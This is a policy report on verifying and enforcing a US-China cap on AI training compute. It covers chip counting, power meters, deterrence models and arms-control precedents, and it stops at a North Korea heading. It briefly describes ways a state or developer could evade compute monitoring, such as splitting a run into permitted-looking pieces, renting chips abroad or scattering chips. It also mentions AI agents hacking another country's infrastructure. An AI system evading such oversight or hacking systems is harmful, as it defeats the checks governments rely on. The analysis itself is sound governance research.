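# Pairing verification with enforcement in agreements on AI compute

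## What an agreement on AI compute would limit and check

Under an agreement on AI compute, governments limit how much processing capacity developers may use for artificial intelligence, and let one another check that the limit holds. This capacity, called "compute", comes from specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them wired together in a data centre. Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, they run huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) until it performs well. In inference, they run the trained model, for customers or for their own researchers. An agreement could cap either use, or both.

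The United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, have no agreement on AI compute. There are proposals, some early hardware and a new diplomatic channel. The main motive for the proposals is fear of a race. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025), written by independent scientists, says that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as a national security priority, and warns of a real risk of an arms race. A government willing to slow down may not dare to if it cannot see what its rival is doing.

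### Why the limits fall on chips

Ideally, a government would limit a model's dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can yet prove to a suspicious rival what a model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that techniques for reading a model's inner workings ("interpretability") are too weak for this. Developers often struggle to establish the properties of their own models. Data and algorithms are no easier to police, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

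Chips are easier to limit and check. Frontier developers need a great many of them, and the scientists estimate that training compute has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. That many chips fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors can count them and measure their speed. A government can also withhold chips from a buyer, which it cannot do with an algorithm once copies are in circulation. Few companies make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification scheme needs the cooperation of only a small number of firms.

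That last argument looks the least likely to last. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, but he was defending American policy at the time. If China does catch up, TSMC's sales records will no longer show what China has.

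A developer can also get around limits by renting chips in a third country. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions covering overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. But these are unilateral export controls, and two Chinese ministries objected to them.

Chips are also only a proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to build equally capable models, so a cap that constrains them one year may no longer do so a few years later.

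### Units and terms

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. Because data centres hold a mixture of chip models, analysts convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Two stocks with the same H100-equivalent figure can still differ in how useful they are for training, because the conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips.

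A declared site is a data centre that a party has reported to the others and opened to monitoring. AI chips outside any declared site are hidden capacity, whether their owner concealed them or nobody ever listed them.

Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party keeps to the agreement, and judging that evidence. The judging matters as much as the collecting, because someone has to interpret a power reading before it can show whether a party has complied. Enforcement means any response that removes the gain from a violation or penalizes it, from a government resuming its own halted work after a rival cheats to a government bombing a data centre.

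### Rules, institutions and technical means

An agreement on AI compute needs rules that define what the parties may not do, institutions that apply the rules, and technical means of collecting evidence. Any one of these can fail even if the others work. Good sensors are of little use if no one has the authority to read their data, and a strong inspectorate can do little with a rule too vague to test.

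"No dangerous AI" is too vague to test. "No training run above 10^26 FLOP" is testable, at least in principle. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* offers further examples of claims that an outsider could check:

- a given set of chips runs inference only, and no training
- the model running on those chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests
- a training run follows code and data that the parties have agreed on.

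Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in such claims being checkable. It presents the list as provisional and asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them. The question is sensible because some of the tools help check only one claim.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a reporting scheme in which a developer would notify its government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The compute supplier would check that notice before granting access to a large cluster, and smaller projects would be exempt. The Board considered the scheme technically feasible but did not address the politics. Between rivals, politics is most of the problem, because someone must also decide who may inspect, how quickly, and who declares a breach.

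Neither country currently has anything close to this. In an interview with The Indian Express, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao said that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory during development. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed such evaluators for the United States, but as Zhao noted, this is not current regulation. An evaluator whom one government trusts would still not let the other government see inside the laboratory.

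The technical means are at very different stages of development. The nearest to use are tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, which engineers could add to existing data centres. These devices record how much energy the chips use and how they communicate over time, but cannot establish what the chips are computing. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, goes further by letting two parties run code that both have reviewed on inputs that each keeps secret, and learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubted, however, that the secrecy would hold against every state-level attacker. Future chips might have verification built in. Among experts who considered that option for use between states, the optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

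Pilot work has begun at the scale of racks. Amodo is building a system on one rack of H200s that taps the network traffic and recomputes work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test bed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team attacks the verification mechanisms and publishes its findings, including failures. These tests deserve more weight than a vendor's own demonstration because the attackers control the test plan. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. It also cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and calls for research that both countries can trust.

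### "Trust, but verify"

People who work on AI verification often borrow the phrase "trust, but verify" from nuclear arms control. It translates a Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*, which US President Ronald Reagan adopted in his dealings with the Soviet Union. He repeated it in December 1987, when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it let each side send inspectors to the other's missile sites.

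A government can use verification to learn whether its partner is cheating, but it must still decide how to respond to cheating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board named three things verification could do for leaders: detect non-compliance, deter deliberate violations, and build confidence among parties that comply. Inspection alone can detect non-compliance and build much of that confidence. It can deter violations only if would-be violators expect consequences once the inspectors report.

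Because chips are physical, governments can cut off the supply of new chips or switch off existing ones. An agreement on compute could in principle use these measures to respond when checks find a violation.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not announced any limits on compute or any inspections. They have spent the year building a new channel for talks. Officials had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

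According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, which asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. The letter did not commit them to slowing down.

Diplomacy had restarted a little earlier, with Presidents Trump and Xi agreeing in May to open talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Xi's state visit to the United States followed within days. Under the seventh item in the official Chinese list of results, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables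 and Understandings* (2026), the governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

Washington announced the same outcome under another name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably one of presentation, but a treaty would need one defined term.

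An incident channel is useful in its own right. If AI agents from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, the first country's government would want a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel would only let the two governments talk. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wanted to know whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Zhao gave The Indian Express a reason for similar doubts: safety is tied to competition over chips, and Amodei coupled his own call for pacing with a call to block chip sales to China.

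Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding was not in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, but does not mention a military rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Perhaps neither could, because whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation leaves far less physical evidence than a hall full of chips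 does.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"). American companies have also made promises under the White House Accord, but China is not a party to it. The accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

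### An example site

To make the arguments about inspection and shutdown easier to follow, this report uses the same imaginary data centre throughout. It draws 100 megawatts (MW) of power and holds 1,000 racks, the cabinets in which operators stack their servers. Each rack holds about 100 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 100,000. These round figures work out to 100 kilowatts per rack and one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking. A real site would differ from both ratios.

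At full speed the chips would perform about 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second. Training runs reach only part of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of full speed, the site performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days. With only 100 of the 1,000 racks switched on, the same run would take more than nine months at the same efficiency.

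## Why detecting a violation may not prevent it

A government that plans to cheat on an agreement cares less about being discovered than about what will happen afterwards. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in *After Detection*, a 1961 article in Foreign Affairs. Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate concerned how to detect a secret test. Iklé asked what the injured country would do after detecting one. If it would do very little, even near-certain detection would not stop a determined violator.

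### Iklé's argument

Iklé thought a violator could escape the penalty even after inspectors caught it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that a government may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A government that violates an agreement on AI compute could discourage a response by threatening to cut off exports that the other side needs. It could circumvent a chip embargo by renting chips in a third country. Or it could absorb the embargo, if it values the model it has trained more than the chips it will lose.

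In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Iklé had already sorted the possible consequences of a detected violation into four kinds:

- a reaction by world opinion
- a political reaction by the injured country
- military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement
- military and political measures that go beyond restoration.

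Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Political and economic sanctions might restrain a cautious government, but he doubted they would restrain an adventurous one, or that the injured country would keep them up for long if it had other business with the violator. Restoration may also fail to deter cheating, because if the worst outcome is a return to the old arms race, the violator may conclude that it has nothing to lose, a view Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

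That left measures that go beyond restoration, which require the injured country to spend more on defence and accept a more intense arms race. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice" and thought that potential violators would hold back only if they could see that the other side was ready to make it. Credibility is hard to achieve because a government can sincerely threaten such a response when it signs an agreement and still decide, years later, that the response is not worth the sacrifice.

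In *Fred Iklé*, Douglas Feith and Richard Perle write that Iklé also foresaw that officials who had taken political credit for a treaty would find it inconvenient to protest when the other side broke it. The article is an admiring obituary by political allies who both worked for him at the Pentagon, but the incentive they describe is plausible. Koch, Scheber and Guthe found in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) that the Soviet leadership seems to have counted on a mild response when it built an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk that was likely to be detected.

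Roberts gives some reasons to be less pessimistic than Iklé. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, so its presidents and senators evidently did not think that cheating made such agreements worthless. Many of the agreements also had specialised bodies for handling compliance, which Iklé did not anticipate. But Roberts also points out that Iklé's case was easy in one respect, because a country either tests a nuclear weapon or it does not. In biology, the line between permitted and prohibited work is unclear, and some of the work takes place in private facilities. AI compute is more like biology. The same chips can run a permitted service and a prohibited training run on the same day, usually in a company's building, and a government that is unsure what it has seen will hesitate to respond.

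### The argument as a formula

A short formula makes Iklé's reasoning easier to test. Take zero as a government's position if there were no agreement, and define:

- g: the gain from violating the agreement while the other side complies
- c: the payoff from complying
- p: the probability that the other side detects the violation
- r: the probability that a response follows detection
- b: the share of the gain that the response removes
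- L: any further loss that the response imposes.

A response costs the violator b·g + L, and it happens with probability p·r. The government therefore complies if

c ≥ g − p·r·(b·g + L).

Suppose violating is worth 100 to a government and complying is worth 40. A response removes 80% of the gain from violating and imposes a further loss of 40, so the government loses 80 + 40 = 120. The table gives the expected value of violating for different chances of detection and response. The government complies wherever that value is 40 or less.

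| Chance of a response after detection (r) | Detection 50% likely | Detection 90% likely | Detection certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 46 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 35.2 | 28 |
| 1 | 40 | −8 | −20 |

If detection is 90% likely but no response follows, violating is worth the full 100. At r = 0.5 it is worth 46, which is still more than complying is worth. At r = 0.6 it is worth 35.2, which is less. The two are worth the same at about r = 0.56.

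In the top row, even perfect detection leaves the violator with 100, because nobody acts on it. Detection matters in the lower rows, but the formula depends on p and r only through their product. With these numbers, the product must reach 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. If a verification system already catches 90% of violations, better sensors can raise the product by at most a ninth. If the chance of a response is only 0.3, doubling that chance would double the product.

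In the formula, a response that removes the whole gain and adds no further penalty (b = 1 and L = 0) leaves a violator who gets caught at zero. Iklé's "heads you lose, tails we're even" then holds only if the agreement was worth nothing to the violator anyway (c = 0), in which case cheating is the better choice unless detection and response are both certain. If compliance was worth 40, a party would lose that 40 by getting caught, so it will comply once p·r reaches 0.6.

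Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, built a similar model at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, and added false accusations. They assumed that a government would most like to cheat undetected, then to comply and have the other side accept it, then to be caught cheating, and least of all to be penalized for something it had not done. False accusations make compliance less valuable. In the example above, a violator who meets a response ends at −20. Suppose that a compliant party is wrongly penalized one time in ten and then ends at −40. Compliance is then worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40 = 32. Cheating is worth 35.2 at r = 0.6, so the government goes back to cheating. Responding too quickly to a suspected violation can therefore weaken deterrence as well as insult a partner.

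Lippitz and Strait simplified their model by assuming that the inspecting side always responds when it detects a prohibited item (r = 1), which is what Iklé doubted. But they also noted that inspections could make cheating less valuable even when the inspectors find nothing. A government hiding AI chips might have to scatter them among small sites with slow connections, and so get less training from them. If concealment cut the gain from 100 to 50, the chance of a response needed for compliance would fall from 56% to about 14%. If it cut the gain below 40, the government would comply even without any threat of enforcement.

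All these values are invented, and real governments could not measure them. Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimates of p and r, which may be badly wrong. The formula also gives the same result for a cautious government and a reckless one, though Iklé expected them to react differently to the same sanctions.

### When both sides prefer restraint

The formula's case for enforcement depends on g being larger than c, which need not be true. If a government fears an uncontrolled AI race more than it wants to win one, it may prefer mutual restraint to gaining a lead. When both sides have this preference, game theorists call the situation an assurance game. Neither side wants to cheat, but each may do so out of fear that the other will cheat first.

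Suppose that each government values mutual compliance at 40, violating alone at 30, an open race at 0, and complying alone at −50. Let q be the chance that the other side complies. Complying is then worth 40q − 50(1 − q), and violating is worth 30q, so complying is better only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. Two governments that both want restraint could easily fail to trust each other that much.

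If inspections reveal a violation early and the injured side can resume its own work at once, its loss from misplaced trust might shrink from 50 to 5. Complying is then worth 40q − 5(1 − q), which makes it the better choice if q is at least 1/3. Both sides can now comply with much less trust, even though neither has threatened the other. If Washington and Beijing are in this position, detection and the freedom to resume work can be enough.

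But the freedom to resume is a weak form of enforcement. When the injured side goes back to work, the violator loses part of its lead and the benefits of mutual restraint. Iklé would have called this a restorative measure. It is more believable than most threats because the injured government wants to resume anyway and needs no ally's permission. It is weak because it adds no further loss, so in the formula L is zero and the effect depends entirely on b, the share of the gain that resuming takes away.

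With AI, b could be small. The example site from the previous section could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If inspectors discovered the run on the 30th day, the violator would already have the model's weights and could copy them, and the rival's return to work would not delete them. If the model then sped up the violator's further research, its lead might grow while the rival was still restarting its chips. If the rival's return to work removed only 20% of the gain, violating would be worth 80 and complying 40, even if detection and response were both certain.

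A government that could gain an irrecoverable lead might also come to prefer cheating to restraint. The assurance game would then become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The side that complied could no longer limit its loss by resuming, so it would need as much trust as it did before there were inspections. The response would have to come before the training run finished or be more severe, which is the reasoning behind threats of sabotage such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

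Nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence which game they are playing. A government would probably claim to prefer mutual restraint whether or not it did, since it loses nothing by saying so. It is also unsettled how much a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead. An agreement that relies on the freedom to resume therefore depends on assumptions about both the governments' preferences and the effects of a lead.

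### Breaches that nobody planned

Some scholars of international law, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, think that Iklé's determined violator is rare. Political scientists call this group the managerial school. Its members find that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement. They usually blame breaches on ambiguous text, a lack of capacity to comply, or social and economic changes outside the state's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom summarise and criticise these views in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996).

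Such breaches would surely happen under an agreement on compute. A company might fine-tune a model on chips reserved for inference, believing that this did not count as training. A ministry might lack the staff to check private operators, or a power meter might fail. Penalties would not clarify the definition of training or repair the meter. Chayes and Chayes recommend that the parties consult, settle disputes, help one another with money and expertise, and make their conduct more transparent.

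Members of the school also object to punishment itself. Chayes and Chayes question the legitimacy of sanctions because only major powers can impose them on their own and they work best against weak countries. Retaliation over a minor breach can also set off a long series of reprisals. Another member, Ronald Mitchell, argues that a single violation seldom justifies the burden of a response, and that breaching a treaty in return also hurts the parties that kept it. Between the United States and China, harm to other compliant parties is a weaker objection than it would be in a treaty with fifty members, but escalation is a stronger one because both countries can retaliate.

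Chayes and Chayes contradict Iklé on one point. They argue that a high probability of discovery reduces the benefits a violator can expect, and so deters "regardless of the prospect of sanctions". This is plausible when the benefit depends on secrecy, as with a surprise attack, but much less so for a training run, because a trained model works just as well after a rival learns of it. Discovery would reduce the model's value only if someone responded to the violation.

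### The problem of shallow agreements

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with their agreements, but doubt this shows that enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which agreements to sign. They compare the evidence to a school orchestra that rehearses less after budget cuts and still makes few mistakes. The musicians may have switched to easier pieces. Governments may likewise sign agreements that require little of them and comply without any threat, which would produce an impressive record of compliance.

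Downs and colleagues argue that an agreement's depth is what matters, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements create stronger temptations to cheat and need larger punishments. They illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. If either cheats on an agreed cut, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. Two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5%, and even a permanent return to high tariffs can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%.

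Those figures depend on the assumed values, including how much the governments care about the future. The only punishment in this model is that each country goes back to what it did before the agreement. This threat can sustain shallow agreements easily and moderately deep ones with difficulty, but it can't sustain deeper ones. The model also assumes that the injured country can restore the old situation by raising its own tariff, but such a return may not be possible in an AI race.

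Downs and colleagues add that a punishment must at least outweigh what the violator gained, but need not match the damage done to the injured party. These amounts can differ greatly. For example, a training run might do a rival no measurable harm for months and still be very valuable to the country that completed it.

The arms control record partly supports this view. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70% by 1985. Unsurprisingly, neither agreement needed much enforcement. But later treaties made deeper cuts and also had no provisions for enforcement. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the warheads it covered by 40%, and the INF Treaty eliminated a whole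 class of missiles.

Downs and colleagues concede that they have no easy answer to these cases, but suggest that the treaties may look deeper than they were because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. This explanation fits START better than the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved.

Trade offers Downs and colleagues better evidence. Under the earlier rules of world trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and founded the World Trade Organization, they made retaliation automatic unless every member voted against it. The governments that took on heavier obligations evidently wanted better protection against cheating. But Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if few important problems tempt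 states to exploit one another.

A compute cap could be deep or shallow depending on where it is set. The example site would need nearly 800 years to complete a training run of 10^30 FLOP, so a cap at that level would constrain nobody for now, and perfect compliance with it would not be evidence that a stricter cap would be obeyed. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would force developers to give up work that they wanted to do. The record of compliance that the managerial school cites is least reassuring for a cap of this kind.

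Its diagnosis of accidental breaches is still useful. But an accidental breach and a deliberate one can produce the same power reading, and a deliberate violator will claim the meter is wrong. Consultation is a sensible first step, but it also gives a violator more time to finish the prohibited work.

### Audits without penalties: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers the behaviour of frontier models and doesn't limit compute, but it is still instructive because the companies agreed to a good deal of checking, including outside audits, with no legal response to what the checks find.

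The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

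Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, but did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. The measures are not legally enforceable today but could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

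Accounts differ on how much the companies promised. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that they committed themselves to the controls whether or not these become mandatory. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and published in Homeland Security Newswire, quotes the signatories as saying they "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet. Because the rest of the wording states only what the companies believe they should do, it would be hard to call skipping the audit a breach.

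An external auditor can raise p in the formula, but the auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, so r depends largely on people whose company may gain from carrying on. The former CFIUS official notes that the accord does not change the commercial incentive to keep pushing frontier capabilities. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

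The managerial school could defend the accord as a start, since the signatories plan to share good practice and refine their standards. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a starting point for the industry. But AI developers already tested their own models before they signed, so even if they comply, Downs and colleagues would ask how much the accord changed their behavior. The accord is also voluntary, so it does not bind companies that stay out. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.

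### Enforcement within a state and between states

The US government could turn the accord's promises into legal duties. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security, shows what that might look like. It can make a company accept conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government can bind companies that would rather not sign, and a court can settle what a disputed clause means.

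Even within one country, detecting violations doesn't seem to be enough without penalties. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed American environmental enforcement and concluded that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, though he also wanted regulators to give companies more help. Because this evidence concerns factories and regulators, we can't use it to predict how a nuclear-armed state would react to a threat, but it is some evidence against relying on transparency alone.

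No international court can send officers into a data centre against the host government's will. The injured country has to make the accusation, judge the evidence, choose the response and bear much of its burden, while the accused country can retaliate. A domestic regulator can impose penalties routinely, but a government facing a rival power has to make a new political decision each time, and a violator may reasonably expect it to back down.

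Concern for reputation partly makes up for the lack of sanctions. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, notes that states rarely impose direct sanctions for breaches of international law, so the case for complying often rests on a vague estimate of lost reputation. Scholars usually equate that loss with exclusion from future treaties. If exclusion is the only loss, L is small compared with the value of a decisive lead in AI, and a government that expects to win the race may not care much about future treaties.

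An agreement on compute would need both kinds of enforcement. Companies own most of the American data centres it would cover, so the US government would have to control American companies before it could keep a promise to China. It could not do this through the White House Accord, which gives it no power to punish a company that ignores an auditor. The Chinese government would also have to show that its regulators apply the limits to Chinese companies. If inspectors found a prohibited training run, the other government would first have to work out whether the company had defied its own authorities or acted with their approval.

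## What followed when arms control violations were found

Iklé had few modern treaties to test his argument on in 1961. Governments have since caught one another in several serious violations, and the five below are among the best documented. Two were disputes between the United States and Moscow, and in the other three a smaller state faced the UN Security Council. An agreement on AI compute between the United States and China would be more like the first two, because neither government could coerce the other as a coalition once coerced Iraq.

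### The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Large radars can guide such defences, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to put new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outwards. In July 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border and facing across Soviet land. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

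President Reagan reported to Congress in January 1984, six months after the discovery, that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. He dropped the qualifier in February 1985. The United States both made the accusation and ruled on it, with no neutral body involved.

The United States responded without using force. In 1986 it cited Soviet violations, including the radar, when it stopped observing the limits of SALT II, and in 1988 it announced that it could not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. The Soviet government gave way slowly. It let members of Congress tour the site in September 1987, halted construction the next month, and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

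This case is the strongest evidence for patient diplomacy, but two things made it easier to resolve than most. The radar was never finished, so the Soviet Union had not yet gained anything from it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who inherited the project in 1985, also wanted arms cuts more than he wanted the radar. For several years, Soviet leaders got the mild response they had apparently counted on. The correction took six years from the discovery, whereas a government that breaks a compute cap could finish its training run in weeks.

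### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles started at a range of 500 kilometres. Its inspections were unusually close. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe thirty American inspectors who lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. But the inspections ended in 2001, and American intelligence judged that Russia had probably begun secret work on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s.

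In a 2018 statement, the US Director of National Intelligence explained how Russia had disguised the tests. It flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. A developer could similarly try to evade a compute cap by splitting a prohibited training run into pieces that each look permitted.

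The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and published its finding of a violation in July 2014, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia denied the violation and made accusations of its own, including about American missile-defence launchers in Europe. In January 2019 it displayed a launch canister and claimed the missile had a range of 480 kilometres.

After finding that a Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States began with meetings of the treaty's joint commission. In December 2017 it added export restrictions on two Russian companies and started research on a missile of its own. NATO endorsed the finding a year later, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Russia kept the missile, and in August 2025 it dropped its self-declared moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles.

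Of the five cases, this one fits Iklé's argument best. The strongest response was to end the treaty, which freed the United States to build such missiles and took away nothing that Russia seemed to value. President Vladimir Putin had complained about the treaty since 2007, because Russia's neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. The Trump administration had its own reason to leave, since the limits had never applied to China. The threat to end an agreement cannot deter violations if both parties have lost interest in it.

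### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 banned Iraq from holding nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, would carry out inspections to check Iraq's compliance. Sanctions would remain in the meantime.

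Iraq at first denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. On 28 June inspectors chased and photographed a convoy carrying uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work on 7 July, and the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 18 July, only 20 days after the convoy. But the inspectors were already in the country, Iraq had just lost a war, and the permanent members of the Security Council largely agreed with one another.

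The Council responded with inspections and sanctions, and several governments occasionally used force. In January 1993, American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi targets after Iraq had obstructed the inspectors' flights, among other things. Iraq then let the flights resume. By UNSCOM's count, its inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty. But Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, when UNSCOM's evidence and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law led it to admit more.

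Iraq also had reason to doubt that complying would end the sanctions. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In the previous section's formula, she was lowering c, the payoff from complying. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998. Inspectors left that December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

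The inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution, as American troops gathered in the region. This time they had much better access, and they supervised the destruction of dozens of missiles that exceeded the range limit. The invasion of March 2003 cut their work short. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had held no militarily significant chemical or biological stocks in 2003. Saddam had hoped to rebuild the programmes once sanctions ended.

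Arms control in Iraq had both a success and a serious failure. Inspectors backed by a believable threat removed many of Iraq's weapons, but bombing after the inspectors had gone left outsiders knowing less. In 2003 the United States and its partners punished Iraq for weapons it no longer had. Saddam was partly responsible, because he had lied for years and, according to the Survey Group, wanted Iran to stay unsure about his arsenal. Even so, this was a real case of the wrongful punishment that Lippitz and Strait modelled.

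### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

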